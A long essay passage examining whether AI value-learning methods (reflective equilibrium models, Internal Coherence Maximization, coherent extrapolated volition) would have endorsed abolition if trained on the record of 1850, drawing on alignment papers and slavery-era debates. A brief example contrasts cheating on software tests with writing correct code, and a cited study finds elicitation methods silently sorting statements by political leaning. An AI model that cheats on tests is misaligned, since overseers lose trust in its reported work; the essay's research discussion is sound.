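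In simulations with a formal model of this kind, the process brought people's views closer together without leading them all to one answer. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model in which every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community rarely settled on a small number of shared ones. Partial agreement would not necessarily have favored abolition in 1850. White Southern writers had been moving closer together for twenty years, largely toward the view that slavery was a good thing.

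Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights. If faithfulness has a high weight, a machine built in 1850 will keep most of what Americans already believed. If it has a low weight, the machine can depart much further from those beliefs. But it will move toward whichever principle is simple and covers many cases, and "the abler race should govern the other" is about as simple as "all people have equal rights".

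### Letting a language model judge the fit

Under both of these accounts, somebody has to write down which beliefs support or contradict which. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gets most of these connections from a language model instead. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a list of statements true or false without using any human answers.

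It relies mainly on mutual predictability. The program shows a pretrained model every labeled statement except one, along with their labels, and checks how probable the model finds the label of the one left out. It does this for each statement in turn and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all other labeled statements})$$

Here $x_i$ is a statement and $y_i$ is its label. The total is high if a single idea explains all the labels, so that the model can predict each one from the rest.

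Calling every statement true would also make the labels easy to guess. The program therefore subtracts a penalty, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, that counts simple contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The researchers start with $\alpha = 50$, which makes the penalty small by comparison. Halving the probability of one label costs about 35 points, while a contradictory pair costs 2. Because the penalty alone leaves many contradictions in place, the program also repairs them directly as it searches:

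1. It gives random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. It picks another statement, or one it has already labeled, and gives it whichever label the model finds more probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labeling that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. If the total score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen by an amount $d$, it keeps the change anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

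The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. The number $T$, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the start, the program has a 61 percent chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After 2,500 rounds, that chance is about 1 percent. This technique, called simulated annealing, lets the program move away from a poor set of labels early on and makes it more selective later.

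Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with statements about whether lying is more harmless than honesty, and whether cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling lying and cheating that way. The same symmetry exists between the abolitionist and the planter. In Wen and colleagues' examples, the pretrained model favors the first labeling because it has learned from its training text how people use "harmless".

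ICM worked well on ordinary benchmarks. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on ICM's labels scored 90.9 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for one trained on the correct labels. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, a model trained on ICM's labels scored 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for one trained on human labels.

### What it found in modern models

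Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments using four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further on how to behave. One test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on matters such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For each model, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81 percent of the time.

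Another test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements. ICM had an error rate of 4.1 percent, compared with 11.97 percent for the base models when they answered directly and 9.85 percent for the chat versions of the same models.

One of the 38 statements is that the group should not be held in slavery or servitude. All four models had been trained on huge amounts of modern text, in which hardly anyone defends slavery, so the statement's inclusion doesn't show that coherence leads a machine to moral truth, or that it would have done so in 1850. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on methods like ICM, measures coherence by how probable a set of answers is under the pretrained model. It therefore describes the search as unsupervised but the whole training process as semi-supervised.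 On moral questions, much of that supervision comes from the people who wrote the training text.

The correct answers were modern too, since Norm Bank records the opinions of present-day crowdworkers and the Universal Declaration dates from 1948. Many test statements also used the wording "these people have the right to", without a "should". If a model trained on the 1850 record denied such a statement about Black Americans, it would often have been describing the law of the time correctly, but the test would have counted this as an error. All the models made fewer errors on statements about what rights people should have.

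The detailed results also fit the explanation that ICM recovers modern opinion. Its error rate fell a great deal for statements about race, and least for those about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which people still argue about more openly than race. In 1850, though, the rights of Black Americans were among the country's most disputed questions.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested different kinds of moral reasoning. ICM raised the smallest model's accuracy on everyday moral judgments from 67 to 96 percent, but only from 49 to 60 percent on utilitarian reasoning, which the benchmark tests by asking which of two experiences was more pleasant. This is discouraging for the 1850 case, because adding up gains and losses favored abolition then, while everyday white opinion mostly did not.

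### Whose coherence?

ICM can only bring out an idea that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by deciding that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asking the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect good poetry with the sun.

A bigger danger is that the method will sort statements by the wrong quality without anyone noticing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on comments from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. When the instructions asked which comments were factually correct, almost all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy. In a separate test that mixed mathematics with political value claims, the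 methods were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. In 1850, the most prominent difference between statements about slavery might well have been whether they sounded Northern or Southern. A machine asked which statements were right could have sorted them that way instead, with great confidence.

ICM can also produce opposite outlooks, depending on which group the model is told to represent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to label survey questions for groups such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country. The model was then given those labels as examples when it was asked new questions. It predicted the answers of American political groups 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent when the examples came from real survey answers. For thirteen countries, the figures were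 71.7 and 71.2 percent.

They also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, and these did about eight percentage points worse on both surveys. So coherence helps a model extend an outlook to new questions, but it seems to do so for any outlook. With the text of 1850 and an instruction to represent Charleston planters, ICM would probably have produced a very consistent defense of slavery.

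The AI would have had more trouble representing the enslaved, because they wrote so little of the text. Mahbub and colleagues found a similar problem with Nigeria, one of the countries for which ICM did worst. When they added four real survey answers, on the questions where the model was least certain, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points to 70 percent. A builder in 1850 could similarly have asked a few people who had escaped from slavery the questions the model was least certain about. But the builder would first have had to decide that the AI should represent the enslaved rather than the planters, and coherence gives no reason to choose one over the other.

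### Adding facts and theories

Defenders of reflective equilibrium would object that E, H and S are too small a set for a fair test. Narrow reflective equilibrium adjusts only moral judgments and principles. The wide version, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in the 1970s, also requires the beliefs to fit the facts and the best background theories about people and society. Beisbart and colleagues explain that their model can include such theories by holding them fixed and ruling out any moral views that conflict with them.

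This narrows the options, because giving up a belief now means giving up whatever depends on it. With weights of 5 for E, 3 for H and 4 for S, the machine denied H. Suppose the builder adds two facts with a weight of 1 each: enslaved people learned skilled trades, and courts held them responsible for crimes. If these facts make no sense without H, denying H means giving up a total weight of 5 instead of 3. Denying S means giving up only 4, so the machine now denies S.

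Facts could also weaken S, because a machine could check proslavery claims, such as the claim that freed people could not look after themselves, against the testimony of people who had escaped. This is an advantage over only making a list of opinions consistent. But the background theories would also come from 1850, and a builder who included the best-regarded science and biblical scholarship of the time would have added support for slavery along with the facts against it.

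Wide equilibrium also protects E much less. When the weights were 2 for E, 3 for H and 4 for S, the machine denied E, and it would still deny it if new facts raised H to 5 or 10. Evidence about what Black Americans could do does not show that all human beings have equal rights. Calhoun held that liberty was a reward for peoples who had earned it, so he could have conceded that Black Americans were human beings and still denied that they had any right to be free.

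Weakening S to below 2 would preserve E, but the builder could not be sure the facts would weaken it that far. It would be more direct to hold E fixed and adjust the other beliefs to fit it. The builder would need a reason to treat E differently, and an obvious one in 1850 was that Americans had used E to justify their independence in 1776.

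## Applying the principles Americans already professed

A builder who holds the equality principle fixed is extending stated principles instead of maximizing coherence. The builder lists some principles in advance and rejects any practice that conflicts with one of them, however many other beliefs support that practice.

Such a principle has the form "nobody may do $R$ to anyone in $S$", where $R$ is a kind of treatment and $S$ is the scope, meaning the beings the principle protects. The builder must choose which principles to list, how to word them, which beings $S$ includes, and which principle takes priority if two conflict. In the three-belief example, fixing E prevents the machine from abandoning equal rights, but the machine can still reject H and leave Black Americans out of $S$.

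American courts had already tried applying these principles to slavery, with different results. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 stated that "All men are born free and equal". In 1783 the state's chief justice, William Cushing, told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with that sentence, and the 1790 census recorded no slaves in the state. Virginia's Declaration of Rights called all men "by nature equally free and independent", but the delegates of 1776 had added a phrase about entering "into a state of society" to exclude slaves. A Virginia judge later reasoned from the declaration that everyone should be presumed free, but in 1806 the state's highest court refused to apply his reasoning to people of African descent. New Jersey adopted similar words in 1844, and a year later its supreme court ruled that they had not freed anyone.

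### The argument from the Declaration

Abolitionists usually started from the Declaration of Independence. Their argument needs four premises:

1. All men are created equal and have an unalienable right to liberty.
2. Enslaved people are men in the sense the Declaration means.
3. Slavery takes their liberty away.
4. Governments exist to secure such rights.

If all four are true, American governments ought to end slavery, so the argument gets as far as abolition and doesn't stop at condemnation.

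In his June 1848 *Speech on the Oregon Bill*, Calhoun attacked, almost word by word, the claim that all men are born free and equal. He told the Senate that only infants are born, and that infants are neither free nor equal to anyone. He argued that Locke had claimed only that men would be free and equal in a state of nature, and that nobody could live in such a state. He thought peoples who had not yet earned their liberty needed more government.

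The point about infants doesn't support slavery, since white infants are just as helpless and nobody kept them in bondage for life. Calhoun also conceded that "a vast majority on both sides of the Atlantic" treated the principle as an axiom. That concession matters more than his argument against the principle for a procedure that starts from what a society professes.

Others accepted the principle but argued that the signers of the Declaration could not have meant to include slaves, because many signers owned slaves and did not free them. But Jefferson's draft, in print since 1829, used the word "men" for enslaved Africans when it accused the king of keeping open a market "where MEN should be bought & sold". Congress cut the passage, so it is better evidence of what Jefferson meant than of what the other signers meant. Calhoun, who defended slavery and so had reason to deny it, also complained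 that Jefferson had thought Black people as fully entitled to liberty as white people.

The most famous argument that the enslaved were men came too late to be training data, but it shows where the principle led. In *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, delivered in Rochester, New York, on July 5, 1852, Douglass said slaveholders had already conceded the point by passing laws about slaves that nobody passes about cattle. Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, he said, and only two of them carried that penalty for a white man. Southern legislatures also forbade anyone to teach slaves to read.

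The laws he cited were mostly in force by 1850, so an AI could have drawn the inference itself. Kentucky's 1850 constitution, as published by the Kentucky Secretary of State, would have been enough. Its drafters guaranteed slaves accused of felonies an impartial jury trial and also declared that an owner had the same right to a slave as to "any property whatever".

Douglass's argument shows that the law treated enslaved people as responsible human beings. It doesn't show that all responsible human beings have a right to liberty, and Kentucky's delegates had worded their bill of rights to avoid that conclusion. It declared that "all freemen, when they form a social compact, are equal". A machine could extend that sentence as far as it would go and never reach a slave. (The state's next constitution, also published by the Kentucky Secretary of State, has "All men" instead.)

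Douglass answered this too, saying that every man knows slavery "is wrong for him". A Kentucky slaveholder who was asked why nobody could enslave him might have said that he was legally free. But that would not explain why changing the law to enslave him would be wrong. If he said that he was a man, the same reason applied to the people he owned.

The speech extends a second principle that Americans professed, their condemnation of the African slave trade. Federal law had treated that trade as piracy since 1820, while traders who bought people in Virginia and sold them in Louisiana ran respectable businesses. A child born into slavery in Virginia had done no more to lose its freedom than a child seized in Africa. This answers a possible defense of the domestic trade, that only the African trade involved kidnapping free people.

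Douglass made these arguments while claiming that he would not argue, since his listeners already accepted every premise he needed. He thought they needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument". If he was right about them, the procedure looks promising, because an AI trained on their judgments could draw the conclusion they were avoiding.

Defenders of slavery rarely denied that it took away liberty. They argued that freed people would suffer or harm others. Calhoun held that government could limit liberty only as far as the safety and well-being of society required, so his defense depended on a testable prediction about what freed people would do.

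*The Sources of Antislavery Constitutionalism in America, 1760-1848* (Wiecek 1977) uses the term "federal consensus" for the belief that only the states could abolish slavery within their borders. Even the American Anti-Slavery Society accepted this at its founding in 1833. A machine could still conclude that every slave state ought to abolish slavery, whether or not the owners agreed, because the federal consensus ruled out only federal abolition in the states.

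### Two readings of the Constitution

Abolitionists who wanted Congress to act had to deal with the Constitution, which Garrison called a "covenant with death". His ally Wendell Phillips, a Harvard-trained lawyer, published the evidence for that view in 1844. *The Pound of Flesh, but Not One Drop of Blood* (Myers, 2024) goes through the five clauses Phillips relied on. One was the three-fifths rule for House seats. Another protected the African slave trade until 1808, and a third required the return of people who escaped slavery. The other two promised federal help against insurrection and domestic violence, which Phillips took to mean slave revolts.

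None of these clauses contains the word "slave". Phillips interpreted them as the framers and ratifiers had understood them, relying heavily on James Madison's notes of the convention, first published in 1840. He also cited fifty years of government practice. Garrison and Phillips concluded that the free states should leave the Union. An AI that accepted their reading, but was instructed to treat the Constitution as fixed, would have protected slavery.

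Lysander Spooner, another Massachusetts lawyer, argued the opposite in *The Unconstitutionality of Slavery* (1845). He borrowed a rule from an early Supreme Court case that had nothing to do with slavery. It held that a court should read a law as infringing rights only if the legislators expressed that intention "with irresistible clearness". Under this rule, a judge has to give an unclear clause its innocent meaning. The "person held to service" who must be returned could be a runaway apprentice. Douglass later used the same reasoning to argue that the "other persons" in the three-fifths clause could be resident foreigners. Read this way, the Constitution had no proslavery clauses, but it still had a preamble about liberty and a ban on taking anyone's liberty without due process of law.

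Douglass had taught Garrison's reading of the Constitution for most of the 1840s, and he gave it up gradually. An editorial account on FromThePage, a site for transcribed documents, dates his private change of mind to early 1849. In January 1851, as Myers recounts, he wrote to the abolitionist Gerrit Smith that he was sick of "arguing on the slaveholders' side". But he still believed the framers had meant to protect slavery, and he asked whether it was moral to exploit a legal flaw.

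He went public that May in the North Star's *Change of Opinion Announced*, which credited Spooner, Smith and the abolitionist writer William Goodell. He explained that his old position had forced him to "go behind the letter of the Constitution". Garrison responded, "There is roguery somewhere!" Smith was helping to pay for the paper, and an essay in Liberty Matters (2017) asks whether the change can be taken seriously. Myers replies that every side found its own reading of the Constitution useful, so usefulness isn't a reason to discredit only one of them.

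Douglass was most troubled by the objection that the South had joined the Union in return for these clauses, so interpreting them away would cheat it of its side of a bargain. Americans also professed that bargains should be kept. A good reply is that the enslaved were not a party to this one, and two people cannot sign away the freedom of a third. In 1863 Douglass compared slavery to scaffolding that the founders had meant to remove once the building was finished. Myers finds this coherent but short of evidence, since no antislavery founder is on record as approving a federal power to abolish slavery.

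A value learner would have trouble using Spooner's rule as he wrote it, because applying the rule means choosing the just meaning of a law, and the learner doesn't yet have a standard of justice. A narrower rule would avoid this circularity. Courts already read criminal statutes strictly, in favor of the accused, and a builder could require the same clarity from any law that takes away a person's liberty. The only premise needed about slavery would then be that it takes away liberty, which hardly anyone disputed.

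### The letter and spirit of the Bible

The literal text of the Bible was a problem for abolitionists. In October 1845 two ministers, Jonathan Blanchard and Nathan Rice, debated slavery in Cincinnati for eight hours a day over four days. According to *Battle for the Bible* (Noll, 2006), Rice had a much stronger case on particular texts. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy foreigners as slaves, and the apostles admitted slaveholders to their churches. Rice expected slavery to end eventually, by consent, but held that the Bible nowhere called it evil in itself. Blanchard kept returning to general principles of justice, to the verse in Acts that God made all nations "of one blood", and to the Declaration of Independence.

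Many abolitionists relied on the golden rule, since no slaveholder wanted to be a slave. Defenders of slavery usually replied that the rule told a master to treat slaves as he could reasonably expect to be treated in their place. If it required him to do whatever he would want in their place, they said, a judge would have to release every prisoner. But a prisoner has been convicted of something, so a defender who used this comparison had to explain what an enslaved person had done to deserve slavery.

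Noll explains why such arguments persuaded so few people who read the Bible literally. American Protestants had built thriving churches by telling ordinary people to interpret the Bible for themselves. Appealing to the Bible's spirit over its words sounded like the way heretics argued. Leonard Bacon, a Connecticut minister who wanted to call slavery a sin, wrote in 1846 that explaining away the slaveholders in the early churches required "methods of interpretation which will get rid of everything". Opponents of abolition could more easily claim to be defending scripture as abolitionists relied more on general humanity.

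A more careful argument relied on the literal text of the Bible. Francis Wayland pointed out that if the law of Moses justified slavery, it did so only with its own restrictions. Under that law, a master who knocked out a slave's tooth had to free him, and Israelites were not to return a slave who had escaped to them. In Kentucky, the Baptist preacher James Pendleton noted that Abraham had armed his slaves, which few Kentuckians would have risked doing.

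Noll gives three reasons why this approach failed. Defenders of slavery grouped it with the radicals' arguments, most white readers could not accept that the races were one family, and following it took patience and historical knowledge. Only the second would necessarily have kept a machine from following the argument. A literal reader with enough patience would have had to reject the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Still, this argument rules out only slavery as Americans practiced it, not a milder kind, so it falls short of abolition.

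McKenzie, in *Both Read the Same Bible*, cautions that Noll's evidence comes mainly from a small number of prominent theologians, who may not represent ordinary believers. The evidence also comes mostly from white theologians. A Patheos commentary, *Slavery and 'the question of how to interpret the Bible'*, discusses Noll's brief remark that Black Christians had no such dispute about slavery. An AI builder who asked how Americans read the Bible would have received different answers in different churches.

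The three texts also respond differently to the same rule of interpretation:

| Text | Read by its letter | Read by its authors' intentions | Read by its general purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Against slavery | Disputed | Against slavery |
| Constitution | Against slavery (Spooner) | Protects slavery (Phillips) | Against slavery (Douglass) |
| Bible | Permits slavery (Rice) | Disputed | Against slavery (Blanchard) |

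Only the purpose rule gives an antislavery answer for all three, but that alone does not justify choosing it. The dispute over liquor helps test the rule. The Bible permits wine, but temperance campaigners could appeal to its general concern for self-control and for the families of drunkards. A builder who uses the purpose rule against slavery has to take that argument seriously too. The builder also has to say who decides what the purpose is, a question on which Rice and Blanchard disagreed.

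### Principles on the other side

Americans professed other principles just as openly, including some that seemed to protect slavery. Kentucky's delegates put the right of property "before and higher than any constitutional sanction", while limiting their equality clause to freemen. An AI that ranked principles by how firmly people stated them would put property first in Kentucky.

Ranking principles by how often they appear could give either result. Calhoun himself said that people repeated the equality principle daily. But a count limited to writing about slave law would probably favor property rights and states' rights. Wiecek finds that abolitionists as far apart as the Garrisonians and the moderates accepted state control of slavery, though in different ways.

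Social order was another principle that competed with liberty. Calhoun argued that even the worst government is better than anarchy, so liberty must yield to whatever power prevents anarchy. Defenders of slavery also spoke of a master's fatherly duty to his slaves. Kentucky's constitution allowed the legislature to make owners feed and clothe their slaves and treat them humanely. If an owner refused, the state could sell the slave and give the owner the money.

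These principles look less favorable to slavery when a machine applies them as consistently as it applies equality. If everyone is entitled to property, an enslaved woman has a claim to her wages, and arguably to herself. Douglass told his audience that they had already declared a man "the rightful owner of his own body". A father's authority ends when his children can look after themselves, so a master's authority should have ended when the people he enslaved could do the same. The argument from order again depends on whether emancipation would have caused anarchy.

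Respect for property also allowed for abolition if slaveholders were compensated. Even Kentucky's constitution let the state free slaves if it paid their owners. Nationally, the payment would have come to about $1.3 billion at 1850 prices, some thirty times the federal government's yearly revenue. So an AI that ranked property first could have endorsed abolition in principle and then found it unaffordable. Garrison's society held that any compensation owed was owed to the slaves.

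### Choosing a principle without hindsight

A builder who did not know the answer could still have had reasons to put equality first, such as its place in the founding. But Calhoun objected that the case for independence had never needed it, because Britain's violations of the colonies' charters were justification enough. The clauses Phillips complained of are also in a founding document, so the same reason could favor them.

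People on every side also appealed to equality. In the speech where he called the principle false, Calhoun urged Southerners not to give up their dignity as "equals among equals" in a partnership of states. But nearly every side also supported state control of slavery, so breadth of support cannot distinguish equality from state control.

A preference for principles with few exceptions gives a mixed result. The words "all men" contain no exceptions, but Americans made many in practice. White men over twenty, who came closest to having equal rights, were only about a fifth of the population. A machine that judged the principle by how Americans applied it would conclude that inequality was the rule.

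A better reason to prefer a principle is that its wording is general. If a principle names the group it protects, such as "all freemen", it already assumes an answer to who counts, which is the question the machine is supposed to examine. Preferring general principles also has consequences outside slavery, as it should. In July 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, rewrote the Declaration to read "all men and women are created equal" and demanded the vote for women. A builder who prefers general principles has to accept that demand too, though most builders in 1850 would have found it absurd.

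Because the wording is general, someone still has to decide who "all men" are. Douglass's point about the slave codes suggests the rule that the principle covers anyone whom the law holds responsible for crimes. Statutes in force in 1850 held enslaved people and women responsible, so the rule includes them, and it leaves out cattle. It would also leave out small children, so it can be used only to include people, not to exclude them.

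With general wording and this scope rule, the procedure reaches abolition, provided that the predictions of disaster do not hold up. It does not require knowledge of what happened after 1850. But someone building the AI in Kentucky could have defended a different rule, which followed people's most explicit statements and so put property first. The case for general wording is stronger, because explicit wording often shows only that someone foresaw a challenge. Kentucky's delegates would have had little reason to write a special clause about owning slaves if everyone had agreed that the ordinary right of property covered it.

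### Whether moral progress happens this way

This procedure fits the general theory of the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams (1999), who argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that moral beliefs improve when people deepen their grasp of concepts they already have, and that practices improve when people act on that deeper understanding. On this account, Americans could reject slavery without a new idea of justice, by seeing what their existing one covered. The record of 1850 contained that existing idea.

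Moody-Adams is less encouraging to AI builders in her later *Moral Progress and Human Agency* (2017), where she argues that the sources of moral progress are too complex and too social for anyone to construct a plausible, comprehensive theory of it that tells people how to act. A refinement procedure doesn't have to be that ambitious, but a builder who expects one rule to work on every future wrong is hoping for something close to such a theory.

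Julia Hermann, another philosopher, doubts that moral insight usually comes before changes in practice. In Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, she argues that people work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying out policies and experiencing injustice, so belief and practice change each other. Her article *The dynamics of moral progress* uses abolition as its example and treats changes in people's economic circumstances and in what they can know as the main cause of progress.

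If Hermann is right, a machine trained only on the words of 1776 would have missed much of what made those words persuasive. Massachusetts had been without slavery for more than sixty years by 1850, and Britain had ended it in the West Indies in the 1830s. Americans could examine the results in both places, and a machine could have drawn on them too if its training data included more than statements of principle.

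## What Americans of 1850 would have thought if better informed

Most white Americans had never looked into how emancipation had gone elsewhere, or talked at length with anyone who had escaped from slavery. Under idealized reflection, the AI acts on what they would have judged if they had done both and reasoned well about what they learned.

Yudkowsky explains coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the truth, is box B.

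CEV extends this to everyone alive. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. It then acts only where the predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the actual person. Fred would accept a short-distance wish as soon as he heard the explanation, but would need a long education before accepting a medium-distance one. Abolition was at least a medium-distance wish for a Charleston planter.

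### Knowing more

This test uses only evidence that existed by the end of 1850, although a superintelligent AI might work out facts that nobody knew then. That evidence was already enough to damage several standard arguments for slavery.

The best-known scientific case for ranking the races came from Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who collected skulls. He filled them with seed, and later with lead shot, to measure how much they held. In 1839 he reported averages of 87 cubic inches for white skulls and 78 for Black ones. Scholars still argue about how fairly he measured, but a careful reader in 1850 could have seen from his own figures that the two groups overlapped a great deal. His smallest white skull held 75 cubic inches and his largest Black one held 94. In his 1849 catalogue, ancient Peruvians averaged 75 and native Africans 83. Since the Peruvians had built an empire,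 skull size was evidently a poor guide to whether a people could govern itself. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had also reported in 1836 finding no important difference between Black and white brains.

Morton came to believe that the races had separate origins, as Josiah Nott and Louis Agassiz did. Naturalists usually assigned two animals to the same species if their offspring were fertile, so Nott claimed that people of mixed ancestry were frail and had few children, like hybrids. John Bachman, a Lutheran minister and naturalist in Charleston, answered him in an 1850 book. He compared human families with known animal hybrids and pointed out that people of mixed ancestry had been having children for generations.

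Bachman believed that Black and white Americans belonged to the same species, but he still thought Black Americans were inferior, owned slaves and defended slavery. Most southern ministers also rejected the theory that the races had separate origins, because it contradicted Genesis. An AI that corrected the belief in separate origins would therefore not have changed their defense of slavery.

Some of the false beliefs were about the effects of freedom. The 1840 census seemed to show that insanity was about ten times as common among Black Northerners as among Black Southerners. In 1844 Calhoun, then secretary of state, cited the figures to a British diplomat as evidence that freedom harmed Black people. By then Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, had checked the returns and found towns where the census counted insane Black residents but no Black residents at all. In Worcester, the census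 takers had apparently listed 133 white hospital patients as Black.

In 1851, a few months after the AI's training data would have ended, the New Orleans physician Samuel Cartwright described two supposed diseases of enslaved people. One, "drapetomania", made them run away, and the other made them idle and careless. The AI would already have had evidence against drapetomania, because owners who advertised for runaways often guessed that the person was heading for a spouse or a parent, which is an ordinary reason to leave.

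The advertisements also undermined the claim that enslaved people were content, as did southern politicians' demand in 1850 for a stronger law for recovering fugitives. Contented people would have been hard for abolitionists to lure away, which is how those politicians explained the escapes.

The order in which someone learns such facts could change what he concludes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that slavery is as cruel as the fugitives' narratives describe. Advertisements written by other owners, which he trusts, would multiply his odds by 4. The narratives would multiply his odds by 6, but he dismisses their authors as liars unless he already thinks the chance is at least 25 percent. If he reads the advertisements first, he reaches 31 percent, takes the narratives seriously and ends at 73 percent. If he reads the narratives first,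 he dismisses them, and the advertisements then raise his estimate only to 31 percent.

There is a good reply on questions of fact. CEV can require better reasoning, since "thought faster" also covers thinking better. A better reasoner would reread the narratives after reading the advertisements, and would end at 73 percent whichever they read first.

Attachments are harder to correct. A young man who reads Douglass before he inherits a plantation may grow into a different person from one who inherits first, even if neither makes an error in reasoning. The AI could try these experiences in many orders and act only on what most of the resulting people agree about. Yudkowsky calls the remaining unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to act less confidently where there is more of it.

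### Slavery without the false beliefs

Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) have argued in online discussions that American slavery depended on false or irrational beliefs, so an AI could have ended it by correcting those beliefs. Their best evidence is that Southerners who defended slavery wrote whole books of bad arguments for racial inferiority, which they would have had little reason to do if slavery could have survived without such claims.

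Skeptics reply that both sides in any public dispute use bad arguments, and that false beliefs can also make people kinder, as when someone opposes slavery only because of a mistaken religious belief. The history partly supports them. Virginians had held slaves for well over a century before Morton began measuring skulls, and southern writers produced most of their defenses of slavery after abolitionists began attacking it in the early 1830s. For the planters, the false beliefs look more like a response to criticism than the original reason for slavery. They may have mattered more to white Northerners, who had less to gain from slavery and whose tolerance slavery depended on.

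Several arguments for slavery would have remained after the factual errors were corrected. Slaves were worth more than a billion dollars to their owners, and nobody was mistaken about that. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that in every wealthy and civilized society, one part of the community had lived on the labor of another. George Fitzhugh could still have pointed to the misery of free workers, some of which was real. Aristotle had argued, without a theory of race, that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot direct their own lives and do better under a master.

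Aristotle argued that people who could not direct their own lives should be slaves. A well-informed American who accepted this would have found such people in every race. Douglass had taught himself to write and ran a newspaper, so by this standard he should never have been a slave. An honest Aristotelian would have had to free most enslaved people, but would not have had to reject slavery itself.

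In 1809, Thomas Jefferson gave a simpler reason why the argument from ability fails. He wrote to a French bishop that whatever talents Black people had were no measure of their rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the master of other people. Jefferson's argument defeats the scientific defense of slavery even if Morton was right, but it also means that refuting Morton doesn't establish anyone's right to be free.

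A white American could also have cared less about Black people than about white people without being wrong about any fact. One defender of CEV answered that such a person would have to give no weight to consistency or empathy, and that later generations gave up these attitudes too quickly for them to have been fixed. That is a fair point about whether people can change, but it doesn't show that information alone would change them. A critic in the same discussion noted that CEV is only as good as the values it starts from.

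### A slaveholder in a free society

In *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines bringing a Southerner from the early 1800s to the present, where practically everyone thinks slavery is wrong, and letting him live here for a few years. Alexander doubts that the man would learn many new facts. Everyone already knew that Douglass was intelligent, he writes, and it changed nobody's mind. Even so, he cannot imagine the Southerner continuing to support slavery for long.

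The man might only be conforming. Alexander wonders whether the man would go back to his old views once home, or whether he would have understood something that stayed with him. Alexander also wonders whether a clever enough Southerner could get the same benefit without leaving, by imagining a world where everyone found slavery appalling.

A few real people made similar journeys. Charles Colcock Jones, the son of a Georgia planter, studied for the ministry in Massachusetts and New Jersey in the late 1820s. He wrote to his fiancée that slavery was wrong and that he was not sure he could go on owning people. Then he went home, kept his slaves and became famous for preaching to the enslaved. John Quitman, the Mississippi governor who backed the expedition to Cuba, grew up in New York and acquired his plantations after moving south. Angelina and Sarah Grimké left Charleston for Philadelphia,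 became abolitionists and never moved back. These cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the people around someone can turn them against slavery or toward accepting it.

The imaginary version has the same weakness. It can make people reconsider a belief without showing them whether to keep it. Alexander tried it on his own beliefs and felt that he would still defend abortion rights in a world where people abhorred them, but would have little to say to people in a world that had given up meat. He could also imagine being embarrassed by either set of political views. One of his readers had tried a similar experiment on abortion and changed sides. If a New Yorker in 1850 had imagined a world where everybody accepted slavery, the exercise might have weakened his opposition to it.

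In *Value evolution*, Phil Goetz doubts that reflection changes values at all. He argues that people adopt a moral advance when it benefits those in power. On his account, the North gave up slavery because its growing season was short and it was cheaper to hire workers when farmers needed them. He thinks farm machinery would have led the South to do the same within about fifteen years of 1861.

Commenters on the post disputed this history. Machines did not pick most American cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Factories can use labor all year, so industry should have made slavery more attractive to the North, not less. (The Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond was already using enslaved workers in the late 1840s.) Many tropical colonies, with long growing seasons, abolished slavery before the United States did.

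Another commenter objected that CEV adjusts people's current values as those people would want if they had the time and ability to think them through, rather than forecasting what they will come to value. So even if Goetz were right that money drove past changes in values, reflection might still have led people to better ones. But then history offers little direct evidence of what values they would have reached, because no society has ever reflected in the way CEV describes.

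### Thinking faster

Extra intelligence would have helped anyone who was honestly confused. A Kentuckian who called slavery evil but saw no safe way to end it might have found one, and he could have started by studying the results of emancipation in the West Indies.

Calhoun was one of the ablest reasoners in the country, and he used that ability to defend slavery. If people decide what to believe before looking for reasons, more intelligence may only help them find better arguments for it. A more intelligent Calhoun might give up Morton's skull measurements and the 1840 census and build a defense of slavery that nobody in 1850 could refute.

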